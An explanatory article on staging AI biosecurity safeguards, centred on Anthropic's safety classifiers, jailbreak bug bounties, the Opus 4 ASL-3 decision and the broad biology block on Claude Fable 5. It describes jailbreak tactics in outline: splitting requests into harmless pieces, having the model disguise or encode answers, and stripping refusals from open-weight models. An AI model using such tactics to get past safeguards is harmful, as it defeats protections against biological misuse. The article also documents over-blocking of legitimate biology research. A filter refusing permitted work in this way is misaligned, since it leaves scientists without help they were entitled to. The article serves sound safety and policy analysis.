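# Introducing AI biosecurity safeguards in stages, with an evaluation before each next step

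## What it means to stage a biosecurity safeguard

AI biosecurity safeguards are measures that make it harder to use AI systems to make, obtain or spread harmful pathogens and toxins, or that make such attempts easier to detect. These attempts are called biological misuse, a term that covers only deliberate harm. Accidents in legitimate laboratories belong to the separate field of biosafety. The safeguards range from filters on a chatbot's answers to identity checks on people who order DNA. Many of them hinder legitimate biologists, because the knowledge needed to study a virus overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to misuse it.

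Staged deployment means introducing a biosecurity safeguard in steps, ideally with an evaluation before each next step, instead of switching it on for every user at once. The term also covers relaxing a safeguard in steps when it blocks too much. Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies, makers of biological software and governments all had to decide whether to work in stages, and not all of them did.

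### How AI could help someone do harm

An attack with a biological weapon takes many steps, and few of them are done at a computer. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, says that, broadly, a person would have to obtain materials, then design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Getting information from an AI model is a small part of this process. A model could still help at several points, for instance by explaining technical literature or suggesting why an experiment failed, and Guerra raises the possibility that it could also motivate someone to attempt an attack.

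Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does at a task with the AI than with other available resources. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets the baseline for biology as unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A footnote to Anthropic's equivalent policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), suggests comparing against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. The same model could show less uplift against the 2023 baseline than against the 2021 one.

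Uplift also varies with the user's expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) argues that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers, while experts mostly gain speed and breadth. In the trials it reviews, uplift was clearer on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work.

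General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on enormous amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Almost anybody can use one, so much of the worry is that people without expert knowledge will get it from a model. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules. One such tool, Evo 2, was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs. Design tools generally take more skill to use, and the concern is more about what a capable team could newly make than about beginners. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and then confirmed it in the laboratory, though they think the gap between design and physical result is shrinking.

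The difference matters for safeguards because a language model can decline a request and a design tool mostly cannot. A request in words often gives some sign of what the user wants, but a design tool typically works on a sequence or a molecular structure, which gives none. Chan and colleagues therefore expect safeguards for design tools to rely mostly on controls outside the model. The boundary between the two is also becoming less clear, because software agents now connect language models to design tools and laboratory equipment. An evaluation of the language model alone may miss what the combination can do.

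### The main kinds of safeguard

A safeguard can act at any point from the choice of training data to the delivery of a tube of DNA. A developer can withhold data, for example, by removing material on dangerous pathogens before training so that the model never learns from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry association's guide to the options, lists two drawbacks of this approach. The same material supports vaccine research, and a model may use harmless sources to infer what its developers left out.

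In refusal training, developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This changes how the model behaves without removing what it has learned, so users can sometimes get around the training with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the main model, that read requests or answers and flag those on restricted topics. They add some delay, and they sometimes block harmless requests (false positives) or let harmful ones through (false negatives). Developers can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model, and they appear to do so after launch. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, put the same hazardous questions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on two occasions (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). The share of questions refused rose from 46% to 74%. The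 earlier refusals came from the model itself, while nearly all the later ones came from a filter around it.

Monitoring looks for patterns across a user's requests over time. It can catch someone whose questions each seem innocent on their own, but often only after the misuse has occurred, and developers have to examine the records of honest users too.

Vetted access limits a capability to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. For general AI models, this usually takes the form of trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. For biological design tools, it is commonly called managed access, meaning that the developer controls who may use the tool and how. Guerra points to collections of human genome data, where similar rules protect privacy while still giving researchers access.

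DNA-order screening takes place outside the AI model. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. No law required them to do this when the Frontier Model Forum published its guide in July 2025. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

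Guerra and the Frontier Model Forum both think that no single measure will suffice and recommend several layers. How quickly a developer can reverse a decision matters most for staging. A developer can change a classifier's settings or a list of approved users within days, but changing refusal training or which data to withhold from training usually requires a new version of the model. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it loses control of the safeguards altogether. Nobody can recall the copies, and Guerra's team found that removing the built-in refusals was cheap and easy.

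### Stages and gates

A stage is a period during which a safeguard applies to a fixed set of users and topics with a fixed degree of strictness. A gate is an evaluation between two stages that determines whether to advance, hold or go back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a current example. The company's new models start in sealed research environments, move to practical use by its employees and finally go to outside customers, and a model needs to pass a safety review before each move. If the reviewers could not hold a model back, OpenAI would still have three stages but no gates, because models would advance on schedule regardless of the review results.

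The decision to move to the next stage depends on evidence from the stage before. The Frontier Model Forum describes rollouts that begin with a small group under strict monitoring and widen as the controls are shown to work, and it warns that monitoring gets harder as the group grows. A good result with two hundred vetted scientists is decent evidence that the controls will work for the next thousand scientists, but much weaker evidence that they will work for the general public.

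Developers can stage the safeguard itself, tightening it by applying a new classifier to some users or topics first and the rest later. They can also stage access, starting with a broad block and letting more people or topics through over time. Developers can do both in the same product. For example, Anthropic combines classifiers with exemptions for trusted users, so it could make the public filter stricter in the same month that it exempts more users.

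The harm from a safeguard that is too lax is harder to undo than the harm from one that is too strict. Suppose a developer makes a biology classifier too strict on Monday and corrects it on Friday. A vaccine researcher has lost four days of help, which is a real loss, but she can ask her question again on Friday. If the developer had instead made the classifier too lax, Friday's correction would prevent further dangerous answers, but anyone who obtained one on Wednesday would still have it.

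Over-blocking can ease quickly. SecureBio's BioTIER test has 542 questions, some hazardous and others harmless or borderline. On 29 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the questions it should answer. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Even then, a lot of ordinary biology was still blocked, and the scores don't measure what researchers had lost in the meantime.

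Not everyone agrees that the mistake of being too lax is so much worse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, argues that misuse of hosted models is relatively low-stakes, because a company can withdraw them and people will probably notice small incidents before large ones. That may well be true of many kinds of misuse. But OpenAI tracks biology under its framework partly because it expects the harm to be immediate or to have no feasible remedy, and users keep what they have learned from a model after it is withdrawn.

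### Ways to divide a rollout

A developer that decides to work in steps has to choose what the steps consist of. The methods below often appear in combination.

- A filter can run silently before it blocks anything. The classifier scores live traffic and records what it would have stopped, while every answer goes out as before; engineers call this shadow mode. Reviewers can then estimate false positives on real requests, but the filter protects nobody in the meantime, and the harmful requests that it misses are hard to find.
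- Developers can go by group of users, for instance employees first, then vetted scientists, then the public. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, which the company describes in OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, is for trusted developers working on pandemic preparedness. In GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a governance research group cautions that evaluators have paid less consistent attention to trusted access than to ordinary public release.
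- Dividing by topic means restricting the most dangerous subjects first, or reopening the safest ones first. SecureBio sorts biology into a narrow set of topics that it wants restricted, a riskier middle group for verified researchers, and a remainder open to everyone. Anthropic took the reopening route when it narrowed, in steps, a near-total block on biology in its model Claude Fable 5.
- A rollout by model puts the safeguard on the most capable model first and on weaker ones later or never. That saves effort and spares many users, provided that somebody has measured the weaker models correctly.
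- Governments often work by calendar date, with requirements that take effect on days fixed in advance. Companies get time to prepare. The date arrives whatever the evidence shows, however, so a calendar on its own contains no gate.

Medicine used staged testing long before AI did. A new drug typically goes first to a few dozen people, mainly to test safety and dose, then to perhaps a few hundred patients, and then to hundreds or thousands in a comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment. Bad results in any phase can end the programme. The parallel with AI safeguards is useful but loose, because a person who intends an attack can behave well in the early stages or wait for wider access, while side effects do not depend on anyone's plans.

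The best-known precedent within AI is the staged release of GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it published only the smallest version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was loosening a restriction in stages, with a larger model at each stage. It could have stopped at any point, but it could not have withdrawn a version it had already released, because anyone could download the parameters.

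### Capability thresholds

Whether a model needs strong biological safeguards depends on what it can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. A gate is a decision about the next step of a rollout, although the same tests may inform both decisions. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* separated thresholds from the safeguards they require and named those safeguards AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. ASL-3 is therefore a set of safeguards, while the other labels below are levels of ability.

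| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 (Anthropic) | Protections that include robust classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security controls |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | The model can replace the rare, world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind |
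| High (OpenAI) | The model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Critical (OpenAI) | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full engineering of a biological threat without human intervention |

*CB Threat Models*, an independent summary, matches two threat models, CB-1 and CB-2, to Anthropic's policy. They correspond fairly well to OpenAI's High and Critical levels, since CB-1 and High are mainly about novices and known weapons, while CB-2 and Critical are mainly about new weapons. The companies differ more in what they commit to do at each level. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at High, and at Critical in biology it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate protections. For CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over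 a wider set of uses.

All of these definitions can change. Anthropic's CB-2 used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The company reworded it in May 2026 and called the change a clarification, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records, though the new wording looks harder to meet. OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework by August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, for its abilities in cybersecurity, not biology (*Path to Astra*). Anthropic also concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so much depends on the company's judgement when a new model is ready.

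## Anthropic's first biological classifiers: tested in steps, then switched on at once

Anthropic tested its first biological classifiers for a little over nine months before customers encountered them. It then switched them on all at once on 22 May 2025, when it released its new model, Claude Opus 4.

The testing began with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in safeguards the company was still developing. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal scheme to pay independent researchers for finding safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

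Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it thinks a trick that unlocks only one answer would be of little use to an attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the company's first paper on the method, argues that a novice has many steps to complete and usually cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, and so needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step.

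### How a written list becomes a filter

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content that the classifiers should allow or block. The published chemistry example classes explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. Anthropic's blog post on the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a shorter example, in which recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The harmless half of the list is important because a classifier trained on few examples of permitted chemistry tends to block too much of it.

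Sharma and colleagues turned this list into training examples using a "helpful-only" language model, one trained to be useful but not to refuse. It wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any refusals. The team made more examples by translating and rewording these and by recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and they added harmless material from contractors. If a new threat appears, the team can edit the list and generate a fresh set of examples.

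The finished system had two classifiers, both language models trained further for this task. The input classifier read the user's message. The output classifier read the answer as the main model wrote it and, after each word or word fragment, estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set limit, the system stopped the answer.

A stopped answer cannot resume, so one high estimate anywhere in the text settles the matter. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. The score that they trained the output classifier on was

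(1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far,

where ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, the classifier learned from its estimate at every position, which kept the training stable. By the end it learned from its peak estimate, which is what decides whether a real user's answer stops.

Each classifier can catch attacks that the other might miss. The output classifier can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. The input classifier can catch a user who tries to agree on a code with the model so that the output classifier can't read the answer. On a sample of prompts from the team's red teaming (deliberate attacks by invited testers), about 14% succeeded against a model with refusal training alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

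### The expert test

For the main test, Sharma and colleagues chose 405 people from 800 applicants and asked them to attack a prototype. About 183 were active, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the figure could be nearer 3,200. The testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards.

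None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard, and none answered more than five when graders required full detail. The best tester's combined reports answered only six in full detail. Using that 60% rate, Sharma and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have about a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers for ten steps in a row, if the steps were independent and equally hard. They present this only as an illustration, because real steps don't meet those conditions and a partial answer is still worth something.

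The exercise also exposed a fault in the surrounding software that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found that the software had let through up to 128 tokens (words or word fragments) after the output classifier flagged the output.

The prototype was impractical as a product, though. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because the team had prioritized robustness above everything else.

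The team then built a more practical version, a filter for chemical weapons with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless content. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it refused about 19 more (0.38 percentage points), an increase that was not statistically significant. Computing use rose by 23.7%. With a constitution like the prototype's, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. At the start of 2025, people had tried and failed to break the unusable prototype but had not yet tried to break the practical version.

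### The public demonstration

Anthropic put a usable version online on 3 February 2025 and invited anyone to attack it for a week. The challenge had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants and estimated their combined effort at 3,700 hours.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic accepted one of their methods as universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000. A five-day demonstration would have made the filter look stronger than it was.

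The winners needed at least 33 hours each and about 50 on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). In some ways their task was easier than a real attacker's. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. However, the winners had only that week, and a real attacker could keep trying for longer.

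Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the pass mark while the demonstration was still running. Willison (2025) thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. His objection is reasonable, especially if the jailbreak gets an answer about the step where an attacker is stuck. In the earlier expert test, over 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question and only four contained answers to the hardest, so a system with no universal jailbreak can still be weak on some questions.

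### Tests of the version for release

The next bounty was the first to target the classifiers Anthropic was preparing for its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the unreleased system, which guarded an existing model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programme closed on 18 May, four days before Opus 4 launched. The bounty and other red teaming revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found a remedy for each.

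Anthropic had reason to run new tests, because the classifiers it meant to deploy were smaller than the ones people had attacked earlier and were set to block fewer harmless requests. The company admits that this could have made them weaker. In automated tests, they blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a collection of effective attacks from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system.

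Anthropic also ran a small trial to see how much a successful jailbreak would help somebody. It split 24 people with a science or engineering background, but no biology, into three groups of eight and asked each person to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and an expert's working jailbreak. The people using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the rest. Those with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet, even though technical problems had given them an extra day. The jailbreak apparently damaged the model's answers so much that they were unhelpful. With such small groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks do the same damage.

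Another experiment measured how quickly the company could repair a weakness. Its researchers generated variations on known attacks and retrained the classifier on them, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Biologists could therefore face far more blocking than an average over all of Claude's users would suggest.

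### The decision on Claude Opus 4

The capability threshold was CBRN-3, which was close to the later CB-1 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be safely below it, but could not say the same of Opus 4, which did clearly better on some of the relevant tests. Some outside testers told the company that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it was better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

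Anthropic acknowledged that none of this established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for acting anyway. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before a model definitely needed them, and it expected to need practice in running and improving them. The paper also notes that judging a model takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. Waiting for a firm answer would have meant delaying the release or going ahead with weaker protections.

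Anthropic called the step precautionary, but its own policy largely required it. The shorter announcement, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, explains that the company must apply the higher standard unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic could still remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

The filter was narrow, unlike the later one on Claude Fable 5. At first it covered only biological weapons, although Anthropic was considering extending it to some of the other categories. The filter's constitution separated prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be legitimate but were relevant to the threat. Anthropic wanted to stop the model from guiding someone through a long process from beginning to end, not to block single facts that anyone can look up or to defend against jailbreaks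 that work on only a few questions. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption, and Anthropic checked them by hand before granting one.

Anthropic did much of this in stages. It tested the system with invited experts, then with the public, and then through a bounty before release, making changes along the way. It also divided the rollout by model, releasing the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the older ASL-2 protections, and by topic, starting with biology.

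The classifiers covered Opus 4 from its first day, without a trial on a small group of customers. This was probably less disruptive than it sounds, because the public had never used Opus 4 without them, and a biologist whose harmless question they blocked could try Sonnet 4. Anthropic could also adjust or withdraw the classifiers later, which makes a sudden start easier to defend.

### Who judged whether the safeguards were good enough

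The policy required safeguards that would make Opus 4 "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote that requirement, interpreted it, carried out the assessment and concluded that it had passed. The arrangement was also voluntary, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out on the day of the launch.

Anthropic had just shown that it could easily change its rules. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it amended a footnote about protecting its models from theft. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the threats it had to cover, and the amendment extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The change did not affect the classifiers, but it eased the security half of ASL-3 shortly before the company had to meet it.

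Anthropic answers the wider objection in its safeguards report. It says that nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk, so it read the requirement as a duty to significantly obstruct the most likely paths to harm. It concedes that others could read it more strictly, but argues that demanding perfect safeguards would not fit a policy that also requires monitoring and quick repairs, and would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefit. It adds that almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when it made the commitment, whereas by the time of the report skilled people needed days of work to produce one.

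The report treats the safeguards as good enough if a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak is available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which is what Anthropic expected. That could be acceptable if an attacker needs help for weeks or months, as the company believes, because a repair would cut the help off. It would be much less acceptable if an attacker needed only one afternoon. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker in that case and is unsure how likely it is. The argument for the safeguards therefore depends a good deal on a threat model that the company has mostly kept secret, understandably, because publishing it could help attackers.

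Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK AI Safety Institute attacked prototypes, and Deloitte and SecureBio advised on the threats. These outside groups supplied evidence and advice, but Anthropic made the final judgement. Later in 2025, the company came closer to an independent check when it asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review a report on whether Opus 4 might itself cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. It published the review alongside the report (Anthropic, 2025). A similar published review of the biological safeguards would have partly answered the objection.

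### The successor system

By January 2026 Anthropic had a replacement. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that further testing found two broad weaknesses in the old design. Some attackers broke a request into harmless-looking pieces. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so the output classifier, which could not see the question, did not flag it.

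The first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but took about 50% more compute to run. The team then put a lighter classifier in front of it, which checked every exchange and passed on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model already produces internally as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra compute. When it flags an exchange, a separate classifier examines it as well, and the system combines their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

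| System | Computing cost, with the old system as 100 | High-risk weaknesses found | Attack queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evaluation of the final system included a stage on live traffic, which the launch of Opus 4 did not. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system ran in shadow mode on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have refused. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The comparison in the table is probably fairer, since it gives the old system a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the improvement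 about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused even less. The clearest gain is in cost, which fell to roughly 1% of the cost of running the model.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. The testers found one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, they would have found three or four. If such discoveries are independent, a system no more robust than the old one would do this well by chance about one time in nine.

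No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours. The same was true of the version with two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did break that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Evidently, a better-equipped attacker may succeed where bounty participants fail. The paper has since appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference, as *Constitutional Classifiers++*, so outside researchers have at least examined the method. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) was still inviting reports of universal jailbreaks in the systems customers use.

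## Claude Fable 5: a near-total block on biology, narrowed in steps

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a filter that caught almost every question about biology. Its earlier filter on Opus 4 had targeted a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic has since narrowed the Fable 5 filter in steps and opened a separate route for vetted scientists.

| Date (2026) | What changed for people with biology questions |
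|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers most biology and chemistry requests |
| June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 for some weeks because of a US export ban |
| 7 August | A retrained classifier lets through far more everyday health and education questions; research requests still go to a weaker model, by now Claude Opus 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic announces that the first vetted scientists have joined a programme for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser biology safeguards |
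| By 10 November | Fable 5.2 blocks fewer biology requests again, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 |

### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Fable 5 belongs to a class of models, called Mythos, that Anthropic at first considered too risky for general release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure. In June it released the next model to the public as Fable 5, with all safeguards in place, and to approved organisations as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

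When a classifier on Fable 5 flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, and the system tells the user about the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day that fallbacks applied to certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic set the classifiers to catch most requests, including many that it knew would be harmless.

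The company gave two reasons. It had become concerned about well-resourced groups doing highly risky research, and newer models were better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect a virus used to deliver gene therapies, although Anthropic had not trained its models for the task. Anthropic sees this as promising for medicine but also as a warning, because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

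Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) went further and said Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in such a programme could make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

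The breadth of the block was largely Anthropic's own choice. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, Anthropic judged that even the more capable Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next risk tier in its policy. It still kept the restrictions on research biology. So a formal threshold does not explain why the filter on Fable 5 was so much wider than the one on Opus 4.

Anthropic's main evidence that the block was tolerable was that more than 95% of early Fable sessions involved no fallback. This overall figure is very little help in judging how the block affected biologists. If 2% of sessions came from biologists and the filter interrupted every one of them, the other 98% could still run without a fallback.

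The evidence on robustness was mostly about cybersecurity. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic announced no comparable result for biology at launch. A filter that blocks nearly a whole subject is probably harder to get past than a narrow one, because an attacker has less permitted material to hide a request in, but this would still need to be tested.

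### What biologists lost

*Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, an article on the drug-industry news site pharmaphorum, describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. Anthropic had partly invited the backlash by promoting the model's abilities in drug discovery while sending most drug-discovery questions to a different model.

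The filter also affected people who were not doing research. When Anthropic relaxed it in August, the company said users would see far fewer fallbacks when interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms or learning biology for a course, and that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. This list probably reflects much of what the June filter had been blocking.

For most of those people the loss was probably small, because Opus 4.8 can explain a blood test well. Professional biologists lost more, since they were likely to need the things Fable 5 could do and Opus could not. Anthropic said in June that its own protein-design experts had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of the drug-design process about tenfold. By September it had reported that, across 12 targets, nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to a chosen target had worked. Anthropic puts the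 usual rate at 10–15%. Two outside organisations tested Mythos 5.1's designs in the laboratory. The tenfold figure is much harder to check, and most scientists outside the company had no way to try the model.

The block put Anthropic in an awkward position. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from a mixture of Mythos and Opus models and acknowledged that life-science research was blocked in the company's most capable model. Anthropic also plans to run its own drug programmes, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, which carries a Reuters interview with Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams. He said the company was always balancing faster development of medicines against the need to limit risk. A drug company might reasonably be uneasy about asking a possible competitor for permission to use the model. However, none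 of this shows a commercial motive for the block, and Anthropic would presumably earn more by selling the model to biologists.

Fallbacks can also complicate research that does go ahead, because a scientist may begin an analysis with one model and receive part of it from another. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor that writes about AI for the life sciences, advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and every fallback, and to repeat any analysis with important consequences. This is sensible but takes time, and a scientist who misses a fallback could attribute a result to the wrong model.

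A scientist could choose Fable 5, the more capable model, and see no benefit. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks, Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5 and 29.0% for Opus 5. The difference is within the margin of error, and Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable 5's score. The safeguards cannot fully explain the low score, because Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% even though its blocked biology tasks still went to Opus 5.

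These figures don't measure the total harm to research. Anthropic has counted fallbacks, but its August post doesn't estimate how many projects researchers delayed, abandoned or moved to another company's model.

### The withdrawal in June

Soon after the launch, Anthropic had to withdraw the model altogether because the Trump administration had imposed an export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* attributes the ban to cybersecurity concerns. The ban lasted some weeks and seems to have ended around the end of June. ERP Today reports that Anthropic launched Claude Science, a research tool for life scientists, when the ban ended, and Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) dates that launch to June.

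Both versions came back, Fable 5 with the government's restrictions lifted and Mythos 5 still limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later version, still lists the notice apologising for the disruption and a later one announcing that the US government had approved Mythos 5's return.

The government halted the whole rollout over a risk other than biology, so people who used Fable 5 for work unrelated to that risk also lost access. The biology safeguards played no part in the halt, as far as the reports show, and it was not a planned gate. Anthropic could comply because it controlled access to the model, but it had little control over when the halt would begin or end, and improving its biology classifier would not have shortened it.

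### The August retraining

On 7 August, Anthropic announced the first deliberate step towards a narrower filter. Its researchers had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses of biology in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught the material they wanted to restrict.

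Anthropic explains the change with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Dual-use requests, which could serve either purpose, are next to the harmful ones, followed by a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway in case it has misjudged them. In June this margin included a large part of ordinary biology. The August update shrank the margin and kept the block on dual-use work.

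In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products. Nursing students probably noticed a great improvement in August, but virologists may not have noticed any, because virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic's method of counting errors hides some of this difference. If a virologist asks an innocent question about her work and the classifier sends it to Opus 5, Anthropic counts this as correct because virology is on the restricted list. Most people would call it a false positive. Anthropic could therefore eliminate every false positive, by its own definition, and still block nearly all the virologists who use Fable 5.

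In August, Anthropic applied the 85% cut to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 70 of every 100 fallbacks came from elementary questions and 30 from research, an 85% cut in the first group alone would leave about 40 fallbacks, a drop of only about 60%. Both statements could be true if nearly all the fallbacks came from elementary questions, but Anthropic has not published the split.

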